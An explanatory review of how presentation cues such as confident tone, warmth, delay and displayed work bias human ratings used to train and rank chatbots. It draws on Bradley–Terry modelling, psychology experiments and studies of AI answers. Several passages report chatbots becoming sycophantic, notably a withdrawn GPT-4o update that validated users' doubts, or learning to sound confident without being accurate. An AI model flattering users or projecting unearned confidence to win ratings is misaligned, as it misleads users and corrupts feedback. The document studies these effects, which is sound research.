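# Presentation effects that bias human raters in AI preference data

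## How preference data are collected and how presentation can enter them

A presentation effect occurs when an answer's delivery changes how people judge it, even though its content stays the same. People might rate the same advice higher when it sounds confident or when a pleasant voice reads it aloud. These effects matter in AI because developers train chatbots on human judgments of which answer is better, and public leaderboards rank chatbots on the same kind of judgment. If delivery sways those judgments, training may reward delivery as well as content.

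Raters are the people who judge answers, and they may be paid annotators, study participants, or users who vote on a website. Preference data are records of which answers raters chose or how they scored them. Developers rely on these records because nobody has written down a formula for a good answer. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

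### From a rater's choice to a trained model

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, or declares a tie if the form allows it. Many forms also ask how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that Anthropic used in its early work. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater has to choose one answer. Developers commonly discard how strong the preference was before training and keep only which answer won.

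A pointwise rating is a score for a single answer, say from 1 to 5. Developers can turn these scores into pairs by matching the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. The crudest pointwise rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that used thumbs data from ChatGPT as an additional training signal.

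Some preference data need no human rater and so avoid the rater bias that presentation can cause. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can label the correct answer as the winner.

Developers use the preference data to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number predicting how highly raters would score the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far training moves the chatbot from its original behavior.

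Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot without a separate reward model, by directly raising the probability of winning answers relative to losing ones. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert derives the method and shows that the trained chatbot still contains an implicit reward model. DPO therefore does not keep out the raters' biases.

### The Bradley–Terry model with a cue term

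The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

P(A preferred) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses either one is 50%. When one response leads by 1, its chance is 73%. To train a reward model, developers adjust it so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a reward of 7 can be interpreted only by comparison with other scores.

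A cue is one feature of delivery that a rater can notice, such as a confident tone, a voice or a delay. With a cue added, the formula becomes

P(A preferred) = σ(Δquality + β·Δcue)

Here Δquality is A's lead over B in quality. Δcue is 1 if only A has the cue, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. β is the weight raters give the cue. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a model of this form to votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Their cues included bold text, length and variety of vocabulary.

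If β is 0.5 and the two answers are equally good, the answer with the cue wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of the votes. If the plain answer is better by 0.3, it would win 57% of the time in a comparison without cues. With the cue on the other answer, the sum is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 in favour of the worse answer, and the better one loses 55% of the time. The better answer wins a majority only when its lead in quality exceeds 0.5, so a cue of this size changes the winner only between close answers. Close pairs do occur in practice. For example, the two ChatGPT answers that Lambert reproduces from his own use hardly differ in content.

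Under this formula, a cue has no effect on a comparison when both answers share it equally. If both answers use the same voice, for example, Δcue is 0 however much raters like that voice. A pointwise rating has no second answer to cancel the effect, so the voice can raise every score.

A reward model that fits these votes learns the 0.5 along with the quality. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training recovers the probabilities with which raters choose one answer over another, if some set of scores can reproduce those probabilities. If no set of scores can, training finds the nearest fit. The result holds whatever the raters' reasons for choosing.

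Training can then magnify the bias. In the ideal case that Lambert derives, an answer's probability after training is its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ), up to a common factor, where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If two equally good answers start out equally likely, and the one with the presentation cue gets an extra reward of 0.5, it becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other when λ is 1, and about 148 times as likely when λ is 0.1. Real training runs may stop well short of this ideal, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect more than its size.

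### Why choices alone cannot separate the cue from the quality

The worked example assumed that β was known, but real preference data contain only the raters' choices, and good answers are often also presented attractively. Suppose that the answer with the cue wins 62% of the time throughout a dataset. Raters might be ignoring the cue, and those answers might be better by 0.5. The answers might instead be equally good and the cue worth 0.5, or quality and the cue might contribute 0.25 each. The votes would look the same in all three cases, so collecting more votes of the same kind would not show which one is true.

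Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. When two features always occur together, nobody can disentangle their effects. They also show that a correlation well short of perfect does harm. They took UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-scored answers, and picked the winner of each pair by a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. Then they trained reward models on subsets in which the two features correlated more or less strongly, and tested them on new pairs:

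| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy where the correlation turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. These labels contained no human bias, and both features concerned content, yet the reward models increasingly treated one as the other. The same should happen with correctness and a confident tone.

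The people who ask the questions can also create a correlation between style and preference. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and prefer them that way. A reward model trained on their votes might well learn to favor jargon for everyone.

The French votes have the same problem. Chatbots that used more bold text, lists and headings had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that formatting may sway voters, or that stronger models may also organise their answers better. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data how much each contributes, and they call for experiments that vary presentation while keeping content fixed. Such experiments use matched pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. This design sets Δquality to zero, so any reliable departure from a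 50% split must come from the cue.

Even then, different patterns of rater behavior could produce a figure of 62%. Every rater may lean slightly toward the cue, or a quarter may always choose it while the rest choose at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that single forced choices from anonymous raters reveal only the average lean. Asking each rater twice can help distinguish the two cases, as long as raters do not simply repeat a vote they remember. If all raters have the same slight lean, they contradict their own earlier votes about 47% of the time, as often as they contradict another rater's. If a quarter always choose the cue, the overall rate of self-contradiction is about 38%.

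A tie option also helps by showing how many raters had no preference. Without one, these raters must pick a response anyway. In their proof, Saravanan and colleagues assume that they pick either response with equal probability, because this is the most favourable case for forced choice. In practice, a presentation cue could easily bias the choice.

### Where cues come from

Cues fall into three groups:

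- In the wording: how confident the answer sounds, its tone, and how complex its sentences and vocabulary are.
- Around the answer: the system's name or label, the time it takes to reply, and any work it displays, such as reasoning steps.
- In the channel: whether the rater reads or hears the answer, what the voice is like, and whether the system has a face or a body.

Experimenters can hold content fixed most easily when they vary cues around the answer. For example, they can delay a text by five seconds without changing a word. Timing may well matter, as Lambert remarks that users can take a model for less intelligent if it replies too fast. Wording is harder to vary without changing content, because "this is certainly harmless" and "this is probably harmless" are different claims. A hedge that accurately reports a one-in-five chance of error is content, so a rater who marks it down is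 not reacting only to style. Speech can keep the words identical, but a listener cannot glance back at them.

### When a presentation effect is a bias

Whether raters are wrong to respond to a cue depends on what the developer wants the label to measure. Giving extra credit for a warm voice is an error if raters are meant to judge which text is more correct, but not if they are meant to judge which service people would rather use, since the voice is part of the service. Similarly, delay has no bearing on whether a text is true, but it matters when judging a service because it takes up the user's time.

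In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert argues that style has real value. He writes that Meta's Llama 3 models did very well in public votes, and that the accepted explanation is their more fun personality. If training makes a model more fun, users have gained something. He also grants that longer answers can feel more thorough or even trustworthy to people who judge quickly. This is harder to reconcile with a defence of style, because people may vote for an answer that feels trustworthy without checking whether it is accurate.

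Most rating forms use a broad word such as "helpful", which leaves it unclear what they measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A kind tone merits a higher rating only under the second reading. They accept that inconsistent choices can be usable data, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. But they say a model should not learn variation that depends on surface wording or the order of presentation. That seems right for labels of correctness but too strict for judgments of a service, where the wording is part of what the user gets.

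Even when the goal is to identify correct answers, a rater who cannot check the facts can reasonably favour confident answers if these are in fact right more often. Such preferences can still be flawed training data, because a chatbot rewarded for sounding confident can learn to do so without being accurate, and confidence then no longer predicts correctness.

### The boundary with sycophancy

Lambert defines sycophancy as agreeing too much with the user's stated beliefs or flattering them, even when this makes the answer less truthful. Sycophancy changes the content of an answer, as when a chatbot endorses a bad business plan because the user is fond of it. Criticising the plan in a confident tone is not sycophantic, though the confidence may win the answer votes. Flattery that doesn't change any claims, such as "good question!", is a borderline case and is best treated as tone.

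Sycophancy and a confident tone can both influence a model through the same ratings. After updating GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI found that the model was validating doubts and fuelling anger, and withdrew the update within days. The company thinks that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Lambert mentions an open question about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. A separate rater has no stake in the writer's opinions, which should help against sycophancy, but is just as exposed to the confident tone.

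### What the evidence has to establish

For presentation effects to shape AI systems, a cue has to change raters' judgments, a reward model has to learn that change, and training has to carry it into the chatbot's behaviour. Experiments with matched content can test whether a cue changes judgments, but not what a reward model learns from them. A reward model that receives only text has no data on voice or delay, so these cues can affect it only if they correlate with something in the text.

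Ordinary accuracy checks may not reveal presentation effects. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences, and that reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in standard metrics. These effects can be tested directly by giving the reward model matched pairs and checking whether its scores differ.

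The chatbot's behaviour has to be tested separately from the preference data. Pukdee and colleagues distinguish between what a reward model recovers from the data and what makes it good for training. A chatbot may rarely produce the cue, which leaves little for the reward to reinforce, or the penalty for drifting from the starting model may suppress it. The chatbot may also use the cue far more than any response the raters saw. Testing this requires training chatbots with and without the biased judgments and comparing what they write.

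## What the psychology of judgment predicts

Psychologists studied how delivery affects judgment long before people rated chatbot answers. Much of their work concerns heuristics, the rules of thumb people use when they cannot easily assess something directly. Raters face this problem when they lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, so researchers have used theories of heuristics to predict which cues raters will favor. The original experiments vary in quality, and some of the theories lead to opposite predictions about the same cue.

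### Effort and displayed work

The effort heuristic is the tendency to judge a thing better when more work seems to have gone into it. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues tested it in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004) by varying how long people were told the same work had taken. In one experiment, participants read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours rated it higher and put a higher price on it. In another, participants judged two paintings by one artist. Half were told that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half were told the reverse. Participants tended to prefer the painting they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts were influenced by the hours as much as novices were.

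A third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armor. The number of hours the blacksmith had supposedly worked, 15 or 110, affected ratings more when the picture was blurry and participants had less information. This suggests that signs of effort would influence human raters of AI answers most when an answer is hard to check.

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed: the painting result replicated, the poem result did not, and a revised attempt at the poem experiment was inconclusive. Each person in the poem experiment was told how long one work took, whereas people in the painting experiment saw times for two works, much as they would in a pairwise comparison. That may be why the painting result replicated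 better, though chance or the choice of materials could also explain it.

Judging quality by effort is often reasonable. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* treats effort as a generally reliable sign of quality, since books and papers that take a long time to write and revise are usually better for it. It also suggests that people may assume AI works quickly, which might put AI output at a disadvantage from the start. Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Struggle Premium*, surveyed 70 university students about creative work and found that videos of the process and records of time spent improved their view of AI-made pieces too. A small survey about art is weak evidence about how raters treat chatbot answers.

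Kruger's participants were only told how many hours the work took, but those in *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) watched the work as it appeared to happen. The study had 266 participants search for the same trip on a simulated travel site. Some got results at once. The rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds with a progress bar, and half of the waiting conditions also showed a changing list of the airline sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone received identical results. On a 7-point scale of perceived value, people who saw the work displayed gave the site 5.36 on average, against 4.96 for those who saw only the bar, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer, whether or not the site displayed its work.

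Their second experiment comes closest to a pairwise comparison. Each of 118 people used two rival sites that returned the same flights, one instantly and one after a wait, and then chose between them:

| Wait at the slower site | Chose it when it displayed its work | Chose it when it showed only a progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Buell and Norton fitted a logistic regression to these choices, in which the display had a weight of 1.30. If β in the Bradley–Terry formula were that large, the answer with the cue would win 79% of comparisons between equally good answers.

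Another experiment tested whether the display worked only by informing people. Some participants saw a list of about 100 sites that the service was about to search, then waited 30 seconds without a display. On average, they estimated that it had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the display estimated 28. Yet those who saw the list valued the service less (4.49 against 5.13). Buell and Norton conclude that a display makes people feel that the service is working hard for them, and that they reciprocate by rating it higher. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation, but they measured perceived effort, gratitude and value in the same questionnaire, so people who already liked the service may have reported more gratitude.

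The next experiment varied the amount of work, with the site searching 3 or 36 airline sites. The amount of work had no significant effect on value ratings, but displaying the work did. In *Worth the Wait?*, a study of how chatbots deliver answers, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) take this to mean that the value came from the display rather than the work. But while the display raised ratings from 4.47 to 5.16 with 36 sites, the rise with 3 sites, from 4.44 to 4.65, was not significant. The two gains also did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment, which had 116 participants, leaves open whether displaying trivial work helps.

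Displayed work can also lower ratings. On a simulated dating site, 280 participants received a "perfect match" with the same compatibility score but a more or less attractive photo. When the photo was unattractive, people who had watched the site search for 15 seconds rated it 2.47, and those who got the match instantly rated it 3.24. When the photo was attractive, the ratings were 4.06 after the search and 3.34 for an instant match, though that difference fell just short of significance. If people rating AI answers behave the same way, displayed reasoning should raise the ratings of good answers and lower those of visibly bad ones. A single β cannot describe such a cue, because its weight changes with the quality of the answer. Raters who don't notice that an answer is bad would presumably not penalise it.

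### Impressions of the source

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression of someone changes how people judge that person's separate qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He acted warmly in one film and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

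Students who saw the cold instructor thought that his accent and looks had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made them judge his accent and looks more harshly. By analogy, a friendly tone could raise a chatbot's scores for accuracy as well as for friendliness, and raters might sincerely attribute their choice to the content. Asking about accuracy and tone separately would not necessarily stop tone from influencing the accuracy scores.

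Reputation can have a similar effect. In the three studies of *Rose by any other name*, people rated a poem higher when it carried the name of a highly regarded poet. The researchers concluded that the name had changed readers' judgment without their knowing it, rather than merely leading them to go along with received opinion. A famous company's name on an answer might do the same, which is a good reason for public arenas to keep models anonymous until people vote.

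The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare two hypothetical financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, even though he was overconfident.

Confidence loses its advantage when people learn that it was misplaced. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked participants to judge witnesses who made an error in their testimony. The error hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been sure of the mistaken detail than when they had expressed doubt, and the less confident witness could end up more credible. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*,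 found an exception. People who had shown overconfidence through their manner mostly kept their advantage after participants learned of their poor performance, while people who had stated it in words lost theirs.

A rater who compares two answers once, without seeing the correct one, may never discover an error, so a confident tone should win. It should do worse when raters can check facts or when a long conversation exposes mistakes. The 2019 result also suggests that an error could damage credibility less when confidence is expressed through a confident voice than through the words "I am certain", though those experiments concerned people rather than AI.

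### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easily people take in information, and they tend to attribute that ease to the content itself. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at about the chance rate. Wording can have a similar effect. In experiments on rhyme, people rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than a version ending in "unmasks", even though each person saw only one version.

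Oppenheimer (2006) applied the idea to vocabulary in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. He took personal statements from graduate school applications and replaced ordinary words with their longest synonyms. The 71 students who read them were less willing to admit the applicants with the more complex statements. Swapping words from a thesaurus can produce clumsy prose, so he also simplified a dissertation abstract full of long words. Readers thought the writer of the simpler version was more intelligent.

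Readers also judged an author less intelligent when the same text was in a hard-to-read font. But when the print was faint because the printer was obviously low on toner, they judged the text more favorably. They seem to have overcorrected for the bad printing. These findings suggest that plain vocabulary and clear layout should raise ratings of AI answers, unless raters notice how easy the text is to read and correct for it.

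The wider research on ease has been hard to replicate. One branch studies ease of retrieval, meaning how readily examples come to mind. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, can fully explain 200 significant findings in that branch. The only registered replication, which was planned in advance, also failed to support the effect. Reading a sentence is different from recalling examples, so this does not overturn Oppenheimer's results, but it is a reason to test them on AI text before relying on them.

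### Computers as social actors

Ratings may also depend on who asks for them. People often judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people do the same with computers. Thirty participants completed a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance. Some gave their ratings on that computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. The first group's ratings were higher and more uniform. A second experiment with 30 people replicated the result with computers that spoke.

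The wider account is that people apply social rules to machines out of habit, even if they don't believe machines have feelings. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* to explain why a chatbot's pauses might seem like thinking. The account also predicts that a chatbot that asks "How did I do?" will get better scores than the same chatbot rated on a separate form. Both answers in a pairwise comparison would usually share this cue, so it matters mainly for pointwise ratings.

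The original studies had only about ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, directly replicated the early research and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggests that the effect may be specific to new technology. Chatbots are newer and hold conversations, so the effect could still apply to them, but the desktop experiments can't establish that.

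### Where the predictions conflict

In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found that people judged slow predictions from algorithms less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. When the predictions came from humans, people judged the slow ones more accurate. The paper reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. Efendić and colleagues explain that slowness suggested effort in both cases, but people think prediction is hard for humans and easy for algorithms, so they gave the algorithms no credit for the effort.

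This conflicts less with the labor illusion than it appears to. In Buell and Norton's experiments, too, longer waits tended to lower ratings, and ratings rose when people were shown what the wait was for. The chatbot experiment by Tan and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because participants found answers less thoughtful after 2 seconds than after 9 or 20. Perhaps people expect a machine to need some thought to give advice or write, but none to make a forecast. If so, a delay should raise ratings on questions that seem hard and lower them on questions that seem easy.

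A delay may also change how carefully the user thinks. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) propose in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* that a slower response may be better when an algorithm informs an important decision, such as whether to grant parole. If a pause helps raters notice mistakes, it should lower the scores of wrong answers and could make preference data more accurate.

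Findings on complex writing also conflict. Oppenheimer's readers thought less of authors who used long words, but Armstrong (1980) reported the reverse in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*. He gave 32 faculty members easier and harder versions of passages from management journals, with the same content, and they rated the research behind the harder versions as more competent. Academics may expect serious research to be difficult, whereas a student reading a personal statement does not expect difficulty. The reader's goal may also matter. *The "Instrumentality" Heuristic* describes three experiments in which Labroo and Kim found that people pursuing a goal preferred things that were harder to process, because they associated effort with the means of reaching it. Someone using a chatbot to study for an exam might therefore like a demanding answer that would annoy someone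 looking up a date.

Schwarz (2004), in *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, offers a general explanation: what people conclude from finding something easy or difficult depends on why they think it feels that way. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, showed this for effort by prompting participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Participants inferred quality from effort only when prompted to think that good art takes effort.

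This accounts for the conflicting results, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because however raters respond to a delay or a technical term, someone can afterwards name a belief that would have produced that response. To make a prediction, researchers have to measure or set the raters' beliefs beforehand, as Cho and Schwarz did. Different accounts can also predict the same result. Chen and colleagues point out that raters might favor text that appears gradually on screen because it looks like work in progress or because it is easier to follow, and researchers could not tell which from votes alone.

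### From these experiments to AI raters

Most of these studies concern people, products or older machines, and few measured anything like the choices that developers use for training. Participants typically rated how much they liked or valued something after seeing one or two examples. A paid annotator may judge hundreds of answers under written guidelines, which could weaken a bias or, if the annotator gets tired, strengthen it. The studies are most useful for suggesting which cues to test and which direction of bias to expect, but they do not provide a value of β for AI answers.

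| Cue | Account | Predicted effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed hours of work | Effort heuristic | Higher, especially when quality is hard to judge |
| Work displayed during a wait | Labor illusion | Higher for good results, lower for poor ones |
| Unexplained delay | Effort heuristic, with beliefs about the task | Higher if the task seems hard for a machine, lower if it seems easy |
| Warm tone or pleasant voice | Halo effect | Higher, even on unrelated qualities such as accuracy |
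| Confident wording | Confidence heuristic | Higher until the rater learns of an error, then lower |
| Needlessly complex wording | Processing fluency | Lower, unless readers take difficulty as a sign of expertise |
| A system that asks for its own rating | Computers as social actors | Higher, if people still treat the system socially |

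## Experiments on confident and complex wording

If people take confidence as a sign of knowledge (the confidence heuristic), raters should overlook mistakes in confidently worded answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reported the first direct test of this on chatbot answers. The models it used, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are now only of historical interest, but how its raters made judgments matters more because people still rate chatbot answers.

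### What goes into an overall score

Hosking and colleagues first examined what a single quality score captures. They collected summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most written by chatbots. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 of these texts for ten kinds of error, including refusals, repetition and factual mistakes. Other crowdworkers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the scores most, while factual mistakes and misrepresentations of the prompt had much less effect.

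Raters may not mind factual mistakes much, but they also miss many of them. In a second experiment, the instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

The first experiment also included pairs in which one answer was a distractor, written by the same model for a different prompt. A rater might see a request for a news summary followed by a sound set of how-to instructions. Such an answer deserves a low mark for relevance, but being off-topic doesn't make its facts less true, and the form told raters to judge factuality regardless of the request. Raters still marked distractors as less factual and more likely to contradict themselves. They didn't penalize them for repetition, refusal or formatting, so they weren't marking distractors down indiscriminately.

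Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression that then affects how they judge each error type, as in the halo effect. Some raters may instead have misread "factually incorrect" as "wrong answer to this question", despite the instructions. In either case, the accuracy ratings would not measure factual accuracy alone.

### Answers written under hidden instructions

In the second experiment, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt and hid it from raters. One version told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for complex language and technical terms. The experiment produced 1,500 answers, some written without an added instruction, and 7,200 annotations. Separate groups of raters judged overall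 quality, errors, and how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate how many errors the answers actually contained.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
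| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers had the fewest errors, and the assertive ones had about twice as many. Crowdworkers also reported that only 2.6% of the assertive answers misrepresented the prompt, while the researchers found that 19.3% did.

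The researchers' figures are less precise than they look. If they divided their 300 checks evenly, each percentage is based on about 60 answers, and the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

A bigger problem is that the hidden instructions changed more than tone. Under the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main analysis and got similar results with them included, but the remaining cautious answers still tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, the cautious version of one model said it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin. Even an unbiased rater could mark that answer down. Because the answers weren't matched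 on content, the experiment can't show how much of the difference in quality scores came from tone alone.

The same caution applies to the best-known figures from this work, which are correlations with overall quality of 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity. Good answers may tend to be more assertive. The rating form also asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, which probably raised the assertiveness correlation because persuasiveness overlaps with quality. Raters also tended to judge simply worded answers as less assertive, so they did not fully separate assertiveness from complexity.

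Complexity had little influence on judgments of fact. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. Complex answers got slightly higher quality scores. This fits the academics' admiration for difficult prose better than the students' dislike of long words, but adults may also resent an answer written for a child, whatever its vocabulary. The experiment is weak evidence on whether raters prefer needless jargon, because technical terms can make an answer more precise as well as harder to read.

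Hosking and colleagues also found that, at the same level of quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores in a different way. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. It is only a hint, because the two models also differed in size, data and much else. Newer chatbots have not become steadily more confident. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures chatbots' style relative to GPT-4o, puts GPT-5-Chat at 0.13 for confident statements, GPT-5.1-Chat at −0.12 and GPT-5.3-Chat at 0.01.

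### Noticing errors when only the tone changes

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to a matched comparison. They showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, an AI model's verdict and the explanation for it. Most of the explanations contained a planted error: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers varied the tone by substituting words, using "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions, "likely" and "suggests" in neutral ones, and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in confident ones. They also checked that these changes had not altered other surface features such as length.

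Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. So the finding that confident wording hides mistakes holds even when the content stays the same. People may read confident text less carefully, or they may notice problems but hesitate to call such text wrong. A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Tone had no detectable effect on how far people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. The confident tone reduced error reports by only 6.5 percentage points compared with the neutral tone. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict more (4.08 on a 7-point scale) than people who caught one (3.30). If catching an error lowers agreement by that 0.78-point difference, the confident tone would raise average agreement by about 0.05 points, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.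 This calculation assumes that noticing the error caused the lower agreement, which the study did not establish. An effect that small could still be detectable in a preference dataset with hundreds of thousands of votes.

### Belief and explanation length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how likely people thought an AI answer was to be correct. Participants each judged 40 answers to exam-style or trivia questions. In the main comparison, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Each step up in stated confidence made people think the answer more likely to be correct, for all three models that supplied the answers.

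People also rated answers with long explanations as more likely to be correct than answers with short ones, and answers without explanations as least likely. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a random correct answer is rated higher than a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.54 for answers with long explanations and 0.57 for answers without any.

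The models rewrote their explanations to suit each level of confidence, so the versions sometimes differed in more than wording. In one physics example, the uncertain version expressed doubt about the direction of two carts that had stuck together, while the confident version gave a sound reason for the same answer. The versions without an explanation avoid this problem, because "I am sure that the answer is A" and "I am not sure that the answer is A" differ only in confidence.

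*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high. The type of explanation did not affect their confidence.

### Reliance and the wish to use a system

People can believe an answer without acting on it, or act on it without wanting to use the system that gave it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured both reliance and the wish to use the system in a preregistered experiment with 404 participants. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on exactly four. Its answers differed between conditions only in their opening, which was a plain "Yes" or "No", a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", or an impersonal hedge such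 as "It's unclear, but it seems like". In the two hedging conditions, the system hedged a random half of its answers, regardless of whether they were right.

| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in its answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

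All four effects of the first-person hedges were statistically significant, but none of the effects of the impersonal hedges were. First-person hedges helped people do better at the task but made them less keen to use the system. Training the system on their opinions as preference data would have pushed it away from the more useful wording.

The gain in accuracy depends on the system's high error rate. The system was wrong half the time, and people without access to it got 74.2% right, more than any group that used it, so anything that made users more suspicious was likely to help. If a system were nearly always right, random hedges would presumably lead people to get fewer answers right. Users may also have been reasonable in wanting to use the system less, since hedges that appear equally often on right and wrong answers do little to help users tell them apart.

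Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied reliance with a trivia game about capital cities. Players saw the start of an AI agent's reply, but not the answer, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on replies with words of certainty about 90% of the time and on replies with words of doubt about 10%. They also relied on plain replies, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, so a chatbot that says nothing about its certainty comes across as confident.

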